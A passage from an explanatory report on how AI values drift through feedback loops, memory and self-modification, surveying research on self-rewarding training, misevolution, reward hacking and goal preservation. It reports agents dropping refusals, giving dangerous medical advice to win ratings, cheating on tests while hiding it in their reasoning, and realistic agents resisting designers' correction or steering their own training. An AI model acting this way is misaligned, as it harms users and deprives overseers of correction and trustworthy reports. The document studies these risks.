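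In two of Roe and colleagues' three settings, each round retrained the original model on either the latest model's chat answers or its free-form documents. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if it rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in the fourth round or later. Amplification occurred in 12 of the 270 runs that used documents.

The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. In chat training, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had 24 examples of it and almost vanished when it had 26. The researchers took a run that had shown growth and repeated it ten times with the same first model but new random seeds, and no repeat reproduced the growth. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats reproduced it. When the researchers also retrained the first model with a new seed, no repeat showed the original growth.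 Amplification also tended to make the text less coherent, and the model with the most superstitious optimism answered almost entirely in emojis.

The spread-times-agreement formula predicts most of this. Without a judge to prefer some answers over others, the agreement and the expected shift are both zero. Chance can still move a trait, especially when each round uses few examples. Optimism grew when each round used 30 or 40 answers, whereas a mystical and effusive tone held steady with 250 or 1,000.

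The third setting did have a preference built in. It used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, so training favoured any trait that set the latest model apart. Traits often grew when each round continued from the latest model, in some runs to an extreme. The answers mostly stayed coherent, though their sentences became much shorter. The growth in traits almost disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

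Here is a simplified calculation of the restart's effect. Suppose the latest model scores 10 points higher on a trait than the original, and each round of training adds 90% of the current difference, which is 9 points in the first round. If training restarts from the original model, the difference shrinks to 9 points, then 8.1, and the trait fades. If training continues from the latest model, the 9 points are added to the existing 10, so the difference grows to 19 points and then to about 36. The gain, meaning the factor by which the difference is multiplied each round, is 0.9 with a restart and 1.9 without one.

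Roe and colleagues used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so their result may not hold for the much larger training runs of AI companies. They also did not test a judge that chooses among a model's own answers. Their finding is therefore less reassuring about self-judged training than about training on copied text, because the judge's preferences also affect which answers the model learns from.

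### A proof that self-rewarding settles

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a form of self-rewarding settles, which seems to contradict the evidence of confident mistakes and collapse. They define the reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so the most likely answer always scores highest.

They measure the model's hesitancy by dividing 1 by the probability of its most likely answer and averaging over questions. This number, $\kappa$, is 4 if the model always gives its favourite answer a probability of 25%, and 1 if it is completely certain. After $T$ rounds,

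$$\kappa_T \le U + q^T(\kappa_0 - U), \qquad q \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}.$$

Here $U$ is the level at which the bound settles, $n$ is the number of training examples per round, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favourite answer to any question in any round. Because $q$ is below 1, the bound on $\kappa$ shrinks towards $U$, and the effect of the model's initial uncertainty disappears quickly. For example, if $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 0.01, $q$ is about 1/11. If $\kappa$ starts at 100 and $U$ is 2, the bound falls to 10.9, 2.8 and then 2.07 over three rounds.

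The proof assumes that the best model for this reward is among those that training can reach, and that in every round the favourite answer keeps at least a minimum probability and a clear lead over the next one. Because the last two conditions cover the whole run, they assume some of the stability that an engineer would want to establish.

The definition of success matters more. Fu and colleagues call an answer optimal if it is the model's own most likely answer. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" 60% of the time, it succeeds under this definition when it gives that answer almost every time. A model that answered "0" to every question with complete certainty would have a $\kappa$ of 1, the best possible value.

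Fu and colleagues describe their result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem supports this if the flaw is hesitancy, but not if it is a confident mistake. For majority voting, He and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1. They present it as a limit on what self-rewarding can achieve. If the initial answer is wrong, training confirms the mistake, and the model can end up in the same state that Fu and colleagues treat as stable.

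In mathematics, an answer key reveals the difference, but there is no such key for how cautious or frank an assistant should be. Fu and colleagues' proof applies only to a judge that scores answers by their probability, not to a model that follows a written scoring guide or to the hardware assistant's judge.

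## Value change through experience after deployment

Self-judged training changes a model's weights, but an agent's conduct can also change while its weights stay fixed, if the agent keeps a record of its past actions and consults it before acting again. If the hardware shops switched off the nightly retraining and rule edits, their assistant would still have its memory of conversations and star ratings. Suppose the assistant omits a warning about solvent fumes, and the customer likes the short answer and gives it five stars. When someone asks a similar question the next day, the software retrieves that conversation and the model copies the short answer. This answer also gets five stars, and the software stores the new rating along with the first.

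Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, describe the memory with a short formula:

$$H_r = H_{r-1} \cup \{(d_r, R_r)\}$$

In round $r$, the model reads the history $H_{r-1}$, makes a decision $d_r$ and receives feedback $R_r$. The software adds the decision and feedback to the history, so later decisions depend on them.

### In-context reward hacking

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of such loops. *In-context reward hacking* occurs when a model causes harmful side effects while pursuing an objective during use. For example, an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter might reread its earlier tweets and make the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

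The study identifies two mechanisms. In *output refinement*, feedback leads the model to keep revising what it produces, such as the tweets. In *policy refinement*, feedback leads it to change its course of action. The hardware assistant would be refining its output if it kept shortening an answer to earn more stars, and refining its policy if it started offering refunds before anyone complained. Testing each question only once would miss both mechanisms, because a model that gives a harmless first answer may give a harmful one by the tenth.

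The college essays that GPT-3.5 rewrote and overrated are a case of output refinement. Newer models still have the problem. In *COBALT* (2026), coding models received feedback from faulty test cases, and even the latest models often changed their code to fit the wrong feedback. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

### Misevolution and its four pathways

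Shao and colleagues use the term *misevolution* for unintended and harmful change that results from an agent's own self-improvement. Their study, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines four pathways: memory, model, tools and workflow.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of memory on a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through 50 software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then added these notes to its prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. The number it refused fell from 159 (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%), and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Over the same three rounds, the share of software problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%, so a company that tracked only this figure would have seen an improvement.

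In the model pathway, training changes the model's weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and trains on solving them. All four models trained this way became less safe. One, with 7 billion parameters, refused 31.3% of requests for malicious code before the training and 0.6% after it. Another agent, one that operates a computer, initially refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. After self-training, it opened an image editor and began the task.

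To test tool reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. For example, the first task might lead an agent to write a tool for unpacking archives, and the second might involve an archive designed to overwrite a system file. On average, agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Shao and colleagues report no comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so the result does not show how much harm came from reusing tools.

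The workflow test used a program that searches for better ways to combine calls to a model. After 20 rounds of optimisation on programming tasks, the resulting workflow made three independent attempts at each task, and a final step chose among them. The refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one case, two attempts only simulated contacting an attacker's server, while the third actually contacted it. The final step chose the third because it matched the request most fully, which is a reasonable criterion for choosing among ordinary programs.

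### Shortcuts learned from ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested whether a record of customer ratings could lead an agent to act against its users' interests. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The histories, also written by hand, gave the success rate of every available action and examples of successes and failures. In a medical case, reassuring the user had succeeded 99% of the time, while recommending an emergency room had succeeded only 1% of the time because earlier users had gone there with false alarms and complained.

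A user then wrote that a bullet had hit them in the chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and deep breathing, citing the success rates. Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer in any of the 40 cases. With the handwritten histories, an average of 71.8% of answers were unsafe. The models differed widely. In a run that human judges also checked, an automatic judge counted 39 unsafe answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 from GPT-5.

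The baseline shows that the histories caused the unsafe answers. But the researchers supplied those histories, so it does not show that an agent would complete the loop by producing one itself. The customer service history even included a refund to someone who had only asked about the return policy.

In a separate run that included the whole loop, a customer service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and accumulated its own history from scratch. Shao and colleagues tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. The safety of its answers stayed about the same until round 60, when it fell sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

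This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one scenario with ten test questions. It also depends on how the simulated customers gave ratings, which is unclear. The scoring prompt in the paper's appendix comes from a sales test, where the customer gives a high score only if the agent lies about a drone.

### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. For the self-trained model, they added a short round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of answers. For memory, they instructed the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the final step to avoid unsafe solutions. The last column shows how much of the original loss each remedy recovered.

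| Pathway and measure | Before | After | With remedy | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory: refusals of malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory: unsafe answers in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow: refusals of malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The first row looks best partly because the loss was only 4.5 percentage points. The instruction about memory did little harm to the coding agent's performance, since it still solved 60% of its software problems. But the agent was far from repaired, because it gave unsafe answers in half of the cases.

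Telling agents to check for safety worked much better against other people's malicious tools. When agents had to package public software projects that contained hidden malicious code, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of them without the instruction and 69.0% with it. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues suggest a security scan before storage and another check before each reuse, but they did not test either.

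### The alignment tipping process

Han and colleagues argue that experience after deployment can push an agent past a tipping point, after which it follows immediate rewards instead of the preferences it learned in training. They call this the *alignment tipping process*.

Their first experiment used maths problems. An agent could write Python code, for a deduction of 0.7 units, or reason directly, for a deduction of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. On an easy problem that the agent would solve either way, it therefore netted 1.0 units by reasoning directly and 0.5 by writing code. On a hard problem, writing code was worth the larger deduction if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

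Han and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prefer the tool. One used DPO, and the other used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem. The GRPO version earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for using the tool. Each model then solved zero to five easy problems, with its choices and rewards kept in its context, before attempting one of 157 hard problems. For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without this training. Its tool use fell from 58.6% with no easy problems to 47.1% after five.

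| Easy problems solved first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Tool use, DPO | 59.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
| Tool use, no extra training | 45.2% | 52.9% | 38.2% | 32.5% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| Accuracy, GRPO | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |
| Accuracy, DPO | 62.4% | 52.9% | 43.3% | 52.2% | 44.6% | 49.0% |

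Tool use is a questionable measure of alignment. The agent was prompted to maximise its reward and to prefer direct reasoning on simple problems, so it was following instructions when it skipped the tool on the easy ones. It then wrongly carried the habit over to hard problems, which is a failure of judgement more than of values. One argument for the measure is that the researchers had deliberately trained the agent to prefer using tools, and that preference faded after a handful of rewards. A trained preference for safety warnings might fade in the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

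It is also unclear whether the change was against the agent's interest. After five easy problems, the GRPO version's tool use on hard problems fell by 40 percentage points, which saved 0.20 units per problem. Its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, which lost it 0.70 units per problem at 5.0 units per correct answer, for a net loss of 0.50. But the sample prompt in the appendix, which is followed by a competition problem, offers only 1.2 units. If the models saw that figure during the test, the drop in accuracy lost them only 0.17 units per problem, and skipping the tool left them slightly better off.

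Some of the lost accuracy probably had a cause other than reduced tool use. After one easy problem, the DPO version used the tool almost as often as before, but its accuracy fell from 62.4% to 52.9%.

### A tipping point or a gradual decline

Tool use by the GRPO version of Qwen3-4B fell by 15.9 percentage points after the first easy problem, then by 8.9, 5.7, 4.5 and 5.1. A tipping point should produce the opposite pattern, with slow change that speeds up once the system passes some threshold. Han and colleagues write that the sharpest drop came between the second and third rounds, but in all three versions of the model a larger drop came earlier.

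The gradual decline in these averages could hide abrupt changes. If the model switched suddenly on each problem, but after a different number of easy ones, the average would still decline smoothly. Separate results for each problem could show whether this happened.

A group experiment by Han and colleagues gives better evidence of tipping. Eight agents built on Qwen3-8B decided simultaneously whether to collude, then saw what the others had done and earned. If the number of colluders reached a threshold, everyone's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise the colluders lost 20% and the rest kept what they had.

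At a threshold of four, training against collusion reduced its initial rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion then spread when the threshold was two or four, but declined, often to nearly zero, when it was six or eight. In one run with GRPO-trained agents and a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. The size of the reward mattered less than the threshold. At a threshold of six, collusion among untrained agents increased only when the reward for success was 80%.

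Here the same model moves towards opposite outcomes depending on whether early attempts succeed, as one would expect near a tipping point. However, the researchers built that threshold into the game. "Collusion" is a harsh word for the behaviour, because the prompt described it as investing in a shared pool and told agents to maximise their capital. Success benefited everyone, including those who had not invested.

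In a third experiment, eight agents negotiated over figures such as a city's night-time noise limit, with some assigned to argue for a higher figure and others for a lower one. Over six rounds, the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their assigned side. The DPO-trained version rarely did so in any round.

Collusion required agents to observe one another, and coding agents can pick up bad strategies in a similar way. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examines how methods of cheating on tests spread between them. In its experiments, agents submitted code that cheated, but their written reasoning omitted the cheating or presented it as legitimate, so someone who read only the reasoning could miss it.

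### Telling a loop from a one-way effect

An agent can get worse with experience without any feedback loop. For example, it can forget its safety training, even when it trains on harmless material. Shao and colleagues found nothing unsafe in the coding problems that one Absolute Zero model had set itself, yet its rate of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. When they instead trained the original model on the correct solutions from that process, the rate fell to 52.25%. The unsafe answers played no part in producing the training data, so the damage did not require a loop through them.

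An agent's behavior can also change because it follows examples in a long context. The coding agent's notes came from software repairs, and its answers to malicious requests never entered its memory, so the drop in refusals did not affect its later notes. In another test, Shao and colleagues gave agents about 1,300 research plans written by GPT-4.1, followed by a tool that did not work. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 73.3% of 30 cases with the plans, compared with 63.3% without them. Its own earlier behavior had not shaped the plans.

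Repeated behavior is not enough to establish a feedback loop. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the answer hidden in a file the models could open. Three of the five models sometimes cheated, and after cheating once, they almost always cheated again. Cheating may have encouraged more cheating, but a model that had found the file also had its location for later games, and the runs with cheating may have been prone to it from the start.

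Shao and colleagues compared an agent with and without memory in their 40 cases. This kind of comparison, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also uses, measures the whole effect of the memory. To isolate a feedback loop, a researcher also has to stop the agent's changed behavior from influencing the agent in turn.

Suppose the hardware assistant omits the warning in 2 of every 100 answers about solvents. A researcher makes two copies of the assistant and plants in each the memory of a five-star conversation that lacked the warning. The first copy saves its own conversations as usual. The second instead receives the same number of conversations each day from an assistant that never had the planted memory. Both memories grow equally fast, so forgetting or a longer context should affect both copies about equally.

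If the planted memory has only a one-way effect, both copies might rise to 6 omissions per 100 answers and stay there. If there is a loop, the second copy stays at 6 while the first rises to 6, then 8, then 9, approaching 10. The planted memory then accounts for 4 of the 8 extra omissions and the loop for the other 4, so the gain is 0.5. The same design works for training if one copy trains on its own latest answers and the other on answers from the original model.

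None of these studies ran this test in full. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It started agents with a mixture of correct and misleading memories. After each of three rounds, the software saved the agent's answer. In some runs it also saved feedback from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers.

For six of the models, the average share of harmful or misleading answers to plain questions was already 84% in the first round, before anything the agent wrote could be fed back to it. In the third round, the share was 83% when the software saved only the answers and 89% with the biased feedback. For tasks that used tools, the share in five of these models rose from 79% to 86% without feedback and from 78% to 92% with it. Xie and colleagues also ran the models without memory and found them much safer.

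Most of the harm therefore came from the misleading memories the researchers had planted. Saving the agent's own answers added no harm on average for plain questions. It may have added some for tasks with tools, but the questions changed from round to round, so the later ones may have been harder. The extra 6 points from feedback are better evidence because both sets of runs used the same questions. However, the user's comments could have misled the agent even if they had been about another agent's answers, and testing that would have made a useful comparison.

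In the group game, the agents' choices determined the record they read next, so the game contains a real feedback loop. But the prompt also included the threshold, which could have discouraged collusion directly. Researchers could separate the loop's effect from the threshold's by keeping the threshold at four and showing some groups a false report that the first round had failed.

The refund run would be the easiest to turn into a full test. Researchers could restart the agent from its memory at round 50, once with a high rating for the unreasonable refund and once with a low one. Each version would need a comparison copy that received its later conversations from an agent that had never seen that refund.

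## Whether an agent would protect its own values from such loops

Someone who loves their children would refuse a drug that made them stop caring, even if the drug also made them happier. According to a well-known argument, a capable AI agent would refuse changes to its own values for the same reason, and feedback loops would then be less of a danger. The argument has three premises:

- **Present values:** the agent judges a proposed change by the values it has now.
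- **Foresight:** it predicts what the change will lead to.
- **Recognition:** it realises that the change affects its values.

If all three hold, the agent rejects every change that its present values disfavour. Steve Omohundro gave an informal version of this argument in 2008. As *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) summarises it, an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue the same goal, so any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals.

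### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the idea into a proposition. His agent has a *utility function* $u$, which gives every history of actions and observations a score from 0 to 1. It also has a *policy* $\pi$, which looks at the history so far and picks both the next action $a'$ and the policy $\pi'$ that the agent will use afterwards. Each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. The value of a policy after history $h$ is then

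$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha').$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard proves that $\pi^*$ always picks itself as the next policy. Suppose some replacement would do strictly better. Then it must do better after at least one possible observation. The utility so far is the same for both, so the replacement's advantage must come from a better choice of what to do next. But $\pi^*$ can make any choice the replacement could, and it already picks the best one, which is a contradiction.

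Hibbard notes that this agrees with Omohundro's argument and with Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

The proof requires a constant $\gamma$, an agent that changes policy only for a strict improvement, and an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program. The hardware assistant fails the last condition if its memory counts as part of its program, because every customer who leaves a star rating adds to that memory and so changes how the assistant makes judgments.

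### Three ways to value a change

Everitt and colleagues compared three kinds of agent and showed that whether an agent would protect its values depends on how it calculates the value of a change. At every step, each agent chooses an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use next.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts it as if its present policy would keep making the decisions, whatever it changes. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts what the changed agent would do. In symbols, the value of a choice at step $t$ is

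$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}\Big], \quad Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big], \quad Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t\Big].$$

The label under $\mathbb{E}$ shows whether the agent expects its old policy or its new one to act in future.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, the indifferent play that follows the replacement earns 0.2, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

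| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 2.4 |

Continuing to play is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$ to all three agents. The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step after the rewrite, for a discounted total of 10. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the current move and 0.2 for each later one, for a discounted total of 2.4.

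The hedonistic agent fails because the rewrite changes the standard of success along with the behaviour, much as a shop could meet every sales target by setting the target to zero. Everitt and colleagues prove that the rewrite is optimal for this agent in any environment, since no plan can score more than 1 per step. After the rewrite, the agent has no reason to play well. It might care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, or it might not mind being switched off.

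A self-updating system could make this mistake without any command to exploit. If the hardware shops compared versions of the assistant by having each version's own judge score it, any edit that made the judge more lenient would look like an improvement.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite, so it may damage itself by accident. The shops' nightly update resembles this agent. Its judge compares the old and new rules by today's standard, but doesn't account for how the new rules will affect tomorrow's refusals and therefore tomorrow's classifier.

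Only the realistic agent keeps its values. If its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are equally good according to the original utility function. This is because the agent gives every possible observation some probability, so a successor that would act worse after any of them has a lower expected value. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, and a later policy might act badly in others. Hibbard proved that an optimal agent can leave itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger theorem, which covers every optimal realistic agent, including one that breaks ties at random.

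### Protecting mistakes as well

An agent that protects its present values does so whether or not they are right. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers specified the utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers wanted the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent will have an incentive to turn that learning off.

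The timing of a loop therefore matters, because an agent whose values change before it can protect them will later protect the changed values. An assistant that had drifted into refusing every question about varnish, and then became a realistic agent, would have a reason to keep refusing, which would lock in the drift.

The theorem also does not rule out an agent tampering with the information its utility function uses. The realistic chess agent would not rewrite its utility function, but it might alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Similarly, the hardware assistant might reject every edit to its judge and still forge five-star ratings.

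### Small errors of foresight

The realistic agent weighs every consequence of every change perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it makes small mistakes. Their agent's first choice has an expected value at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. They prove that by step $t$, the agent may be doing worse than its original policy would do from there by as much as

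$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most that any agent could earn. This is a worst case, but they show that some agents come within a factor of $\gamma$ of it.

The loss can grow because of discounting. From the starting point, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$, so the agent can overlook a large loss if it is far enough in the future. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the most an agent could earn is 10, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.29 at step 11 and 2.36 at step 31. By step 45, the agent could lose everything it could have earned. The table compares this with other discount factors, keeping $\epsilon$ at 1% of the maximum.

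| $\gamma$ | Most the agent could earn | $\epsilon$ | First step at which the limit allows a total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 460 |

A short-sighted agent can therefore deteriorate much sooner. This suggests a risk for update steps like the hardware shops', which test a rule only on a hundred old questions.

Tětek and colleagues suggest that values can drift even if the error is bounded at every step. Their theorem is slightly narrower, because it bounds the error only in the agent's first choice, judged by the agent's original values. If every later version also made choices within $\epsilon$ of the best by those values, the loss could never exceed $\epsilon$. The damage comes from versions that hand over to worse successors.

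Anyone who really values the future less, at the same discount rate as the agent, would lose at most $\epsilon$ overall. But designers often use discounting to make calculations manageable, and they may care as much about how the agent behaves at step 45 as at earlier steps.

Other errors don't grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world, or too short a horizon. An agent with slightly wrong values and perfect judgement preserves those values exactly, so the error stays the same size. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an agent whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. If its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 instead, it loses at most 1.65. That limit is far above the imperfect chooser's initial 0.1, but the imperfect chooser's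 possible loss passes it at step 28.

These results assume that nobody corrects the agent. They show what an agent with small errors could lose, but not how often real agents would lose it.

### Schelling shifts

The online essay *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* describes a more specific failure of foresight called a *Schelling shift*. In such a shift, an agent doesn't anticipate that changing one of its parameters will make its next version more willing to change that parameter again. The name comes from the Schelling point, which here means a line the agent chooses as a natural place to stop.

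In the essay's example, an agent could perform better by following a constraint less strictly. The agent is sure that it would still obey the constraint at 95% of its present strictness, so it makes that change and intends to go no further. The next version starts from the lower level and sets its own limit at 95% of that, or 90.25% of the original, which the first version would not have accepted.

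Suppose the parameter is the agent's caution. In the table's "Fixed line" column, every version of the agent measures cuts from the original level. In "Moving line", each version cuts 5% of its own level. In "Growing tolerance", less cautious versions also accept proportionally larger cuts, so a version with half the original caution accepts a cut of 10% instead of 5%.

| Edits | Fixed line | Moving line | Growing tolerance |
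|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 15 | 95% | 46% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |

An agent with a moving line removes less caution with each edit as its remaining caution shrinks, while an agent with growing tolerance removes the same amount each time and has none left after 20 edits. The two agents look almost the same for the first five edits, so a short test would barely distinguish them.

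A realistic agent would avoid this because it would predict both how a version with 95% of its caution would treat customers and how that version would edit itself. A commenter on the essay similarly objected that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so its incentives already match ours. The commenter made an exception for an AI that starts well below human intelligence and improves by modifying itself. The essay's author replied that a human-level agent could also misjudge whether a small adjustment was safe, and that competition might lead companies to allow such adjustments.

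The essay's reply is plausible, since the agent has to predict the choices of a more capable successor, and the shift might not appear until ten versions later. But the essay contains only imagined cases, so it provides no evidence of how common such shifts would be.

### Changes that never appear as choices

Even perfect foresight won't help an agent protect its values if it doesn't know it is changing them. In Everitt and colleagues' model, every change to a policy or utility function is an explicit option. They acknowledge that they assume the agent knows which actions modify the agent itself, and call for future work to drop this assumption.

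The refusal loop in the hardware assistant involves no such option. The language model selects an answer to a customer, the judge selects a rule that did well on old questions, and the training program fits the classifier to its labels. Together these steps make the assistant more cautious, but no step compares a more cautious assistant with the present one, so the assistant has no opportunity to reject the change, even if it conflicts with its values.

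The formal model also does not count ordinary learning as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent using a standard method such as Q-learning, which learns from experience which actions bring more reward, does not modify its policy in their sense. The policy is the whole rule that connects histories to actions, and it stays the same as the history grows. By this definition, an assistant that drops its solvent warnings after a run of five-star ratings has kept its policy, because the policy always included dropping them after such ratings. The agent therefore has no self-modification to reject.

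Tětek and colleagues argue that if an agent is part of the world it acts in, there may be no clear boundary between the two, and so no clear definition of self-modification. The assistant's memory file and the ratings that customers add to it could each count as part of the agent or as part of its surroundings.

An agent that understood the loop could consider how every refusal would affect the future classifier. It would then no longer have trouble recognizing the loop, but it would also have a reason to adjust its answers to steer its own training. That could work against training that its developers intended to correct it.

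### Preference instability in older models

The argument also assumes that the agent's values are definite enough to determine which option is best. Suppose an agent would rather be frank than cautious, cautious than brief, and brief than frank. If it judged each proposed edit by these preferences, it could change from cautious to frank to brief and back to cautious, approving every step, even if it made no mistake about the consequences.

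Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, looked for such cycles in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They used 50 random sets of six cards from Dominion, a deck-building card game, and asked the models which card of each pair they would rather add to their deck. They then showed each model the cycles in its answers and asked whether it wanted to remove them.

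GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. It also chose to remove every cycle it was shown, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo kept some. The more capable model thus had more consistent preferences but was also more likely to change them. Lucassen and colleagues use *preference instability* to mean that an agent would change its preferences if it examined them.

They were concerned that agents, which need to reconsider failing plans to complete long tasks, could start to reconsider their goals too. An agent might behave well only because it had never examined a goal that it would reject on reflection. In a separate test, they had the models start solving quadratic equations with a method that could not work. GPT-4 tended to abandon the method at about the point where it would say, if asked, that it should. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

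Lucassen and colleagues call their results very preliminary. Preferences among cards may have little to do with values such as honesty, and the models only said they would remove cycles. Removing a cycle may also be an improvement. Another commenter on the Schelling essay argued that some drift is desirable, because values may need to change to become consistent with one another.

### Six models that edited their own prompts

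Stroganov's experiment gave models the explicit choice that the refusal loop lacks. Each of the six models began with an empty system prompt. It could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and then either adopt it or declare itself finished. Depending on the run, the instructions set no goal, asked the model to make itself happier, or asked it to create a better version of itself. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for a total of 54 runs, each normally limited to 20 versions.

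Stroganov also compared the old and new prompts for a sample of edits from the runs in which the model was asked for a better version. The model answered one of its own test questions under each prompt. A copy of the model with the old prompt then picked the better answer without knowing which was which. If its choice changed when the answers swapped places, Stroganov counted the two answers as indistinguishable.

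| Model | Runs it declared finished | Drafts it rejected | New answer better | Old answer better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

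Both Claude models always stopped by themselves, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped. At version 50 the model described its progress as a "remarkable evolution", but it had mostly swapped words such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded" within the same eight sections. The judge detected no difference from any of its sampled edits.

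GPT-5.1's edits made its answers worse more often than better. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers from before an edit. Even the Claude models' advantage came mostly from their first prompt. Of their six later edits, two made the answers better, two made them worse, and two made no distinguishable difference.

The judge was always the same model as the author, so it could have missed differences that people would notice. The models' own tests were weaker still. In 631 notes and explanations, no model mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

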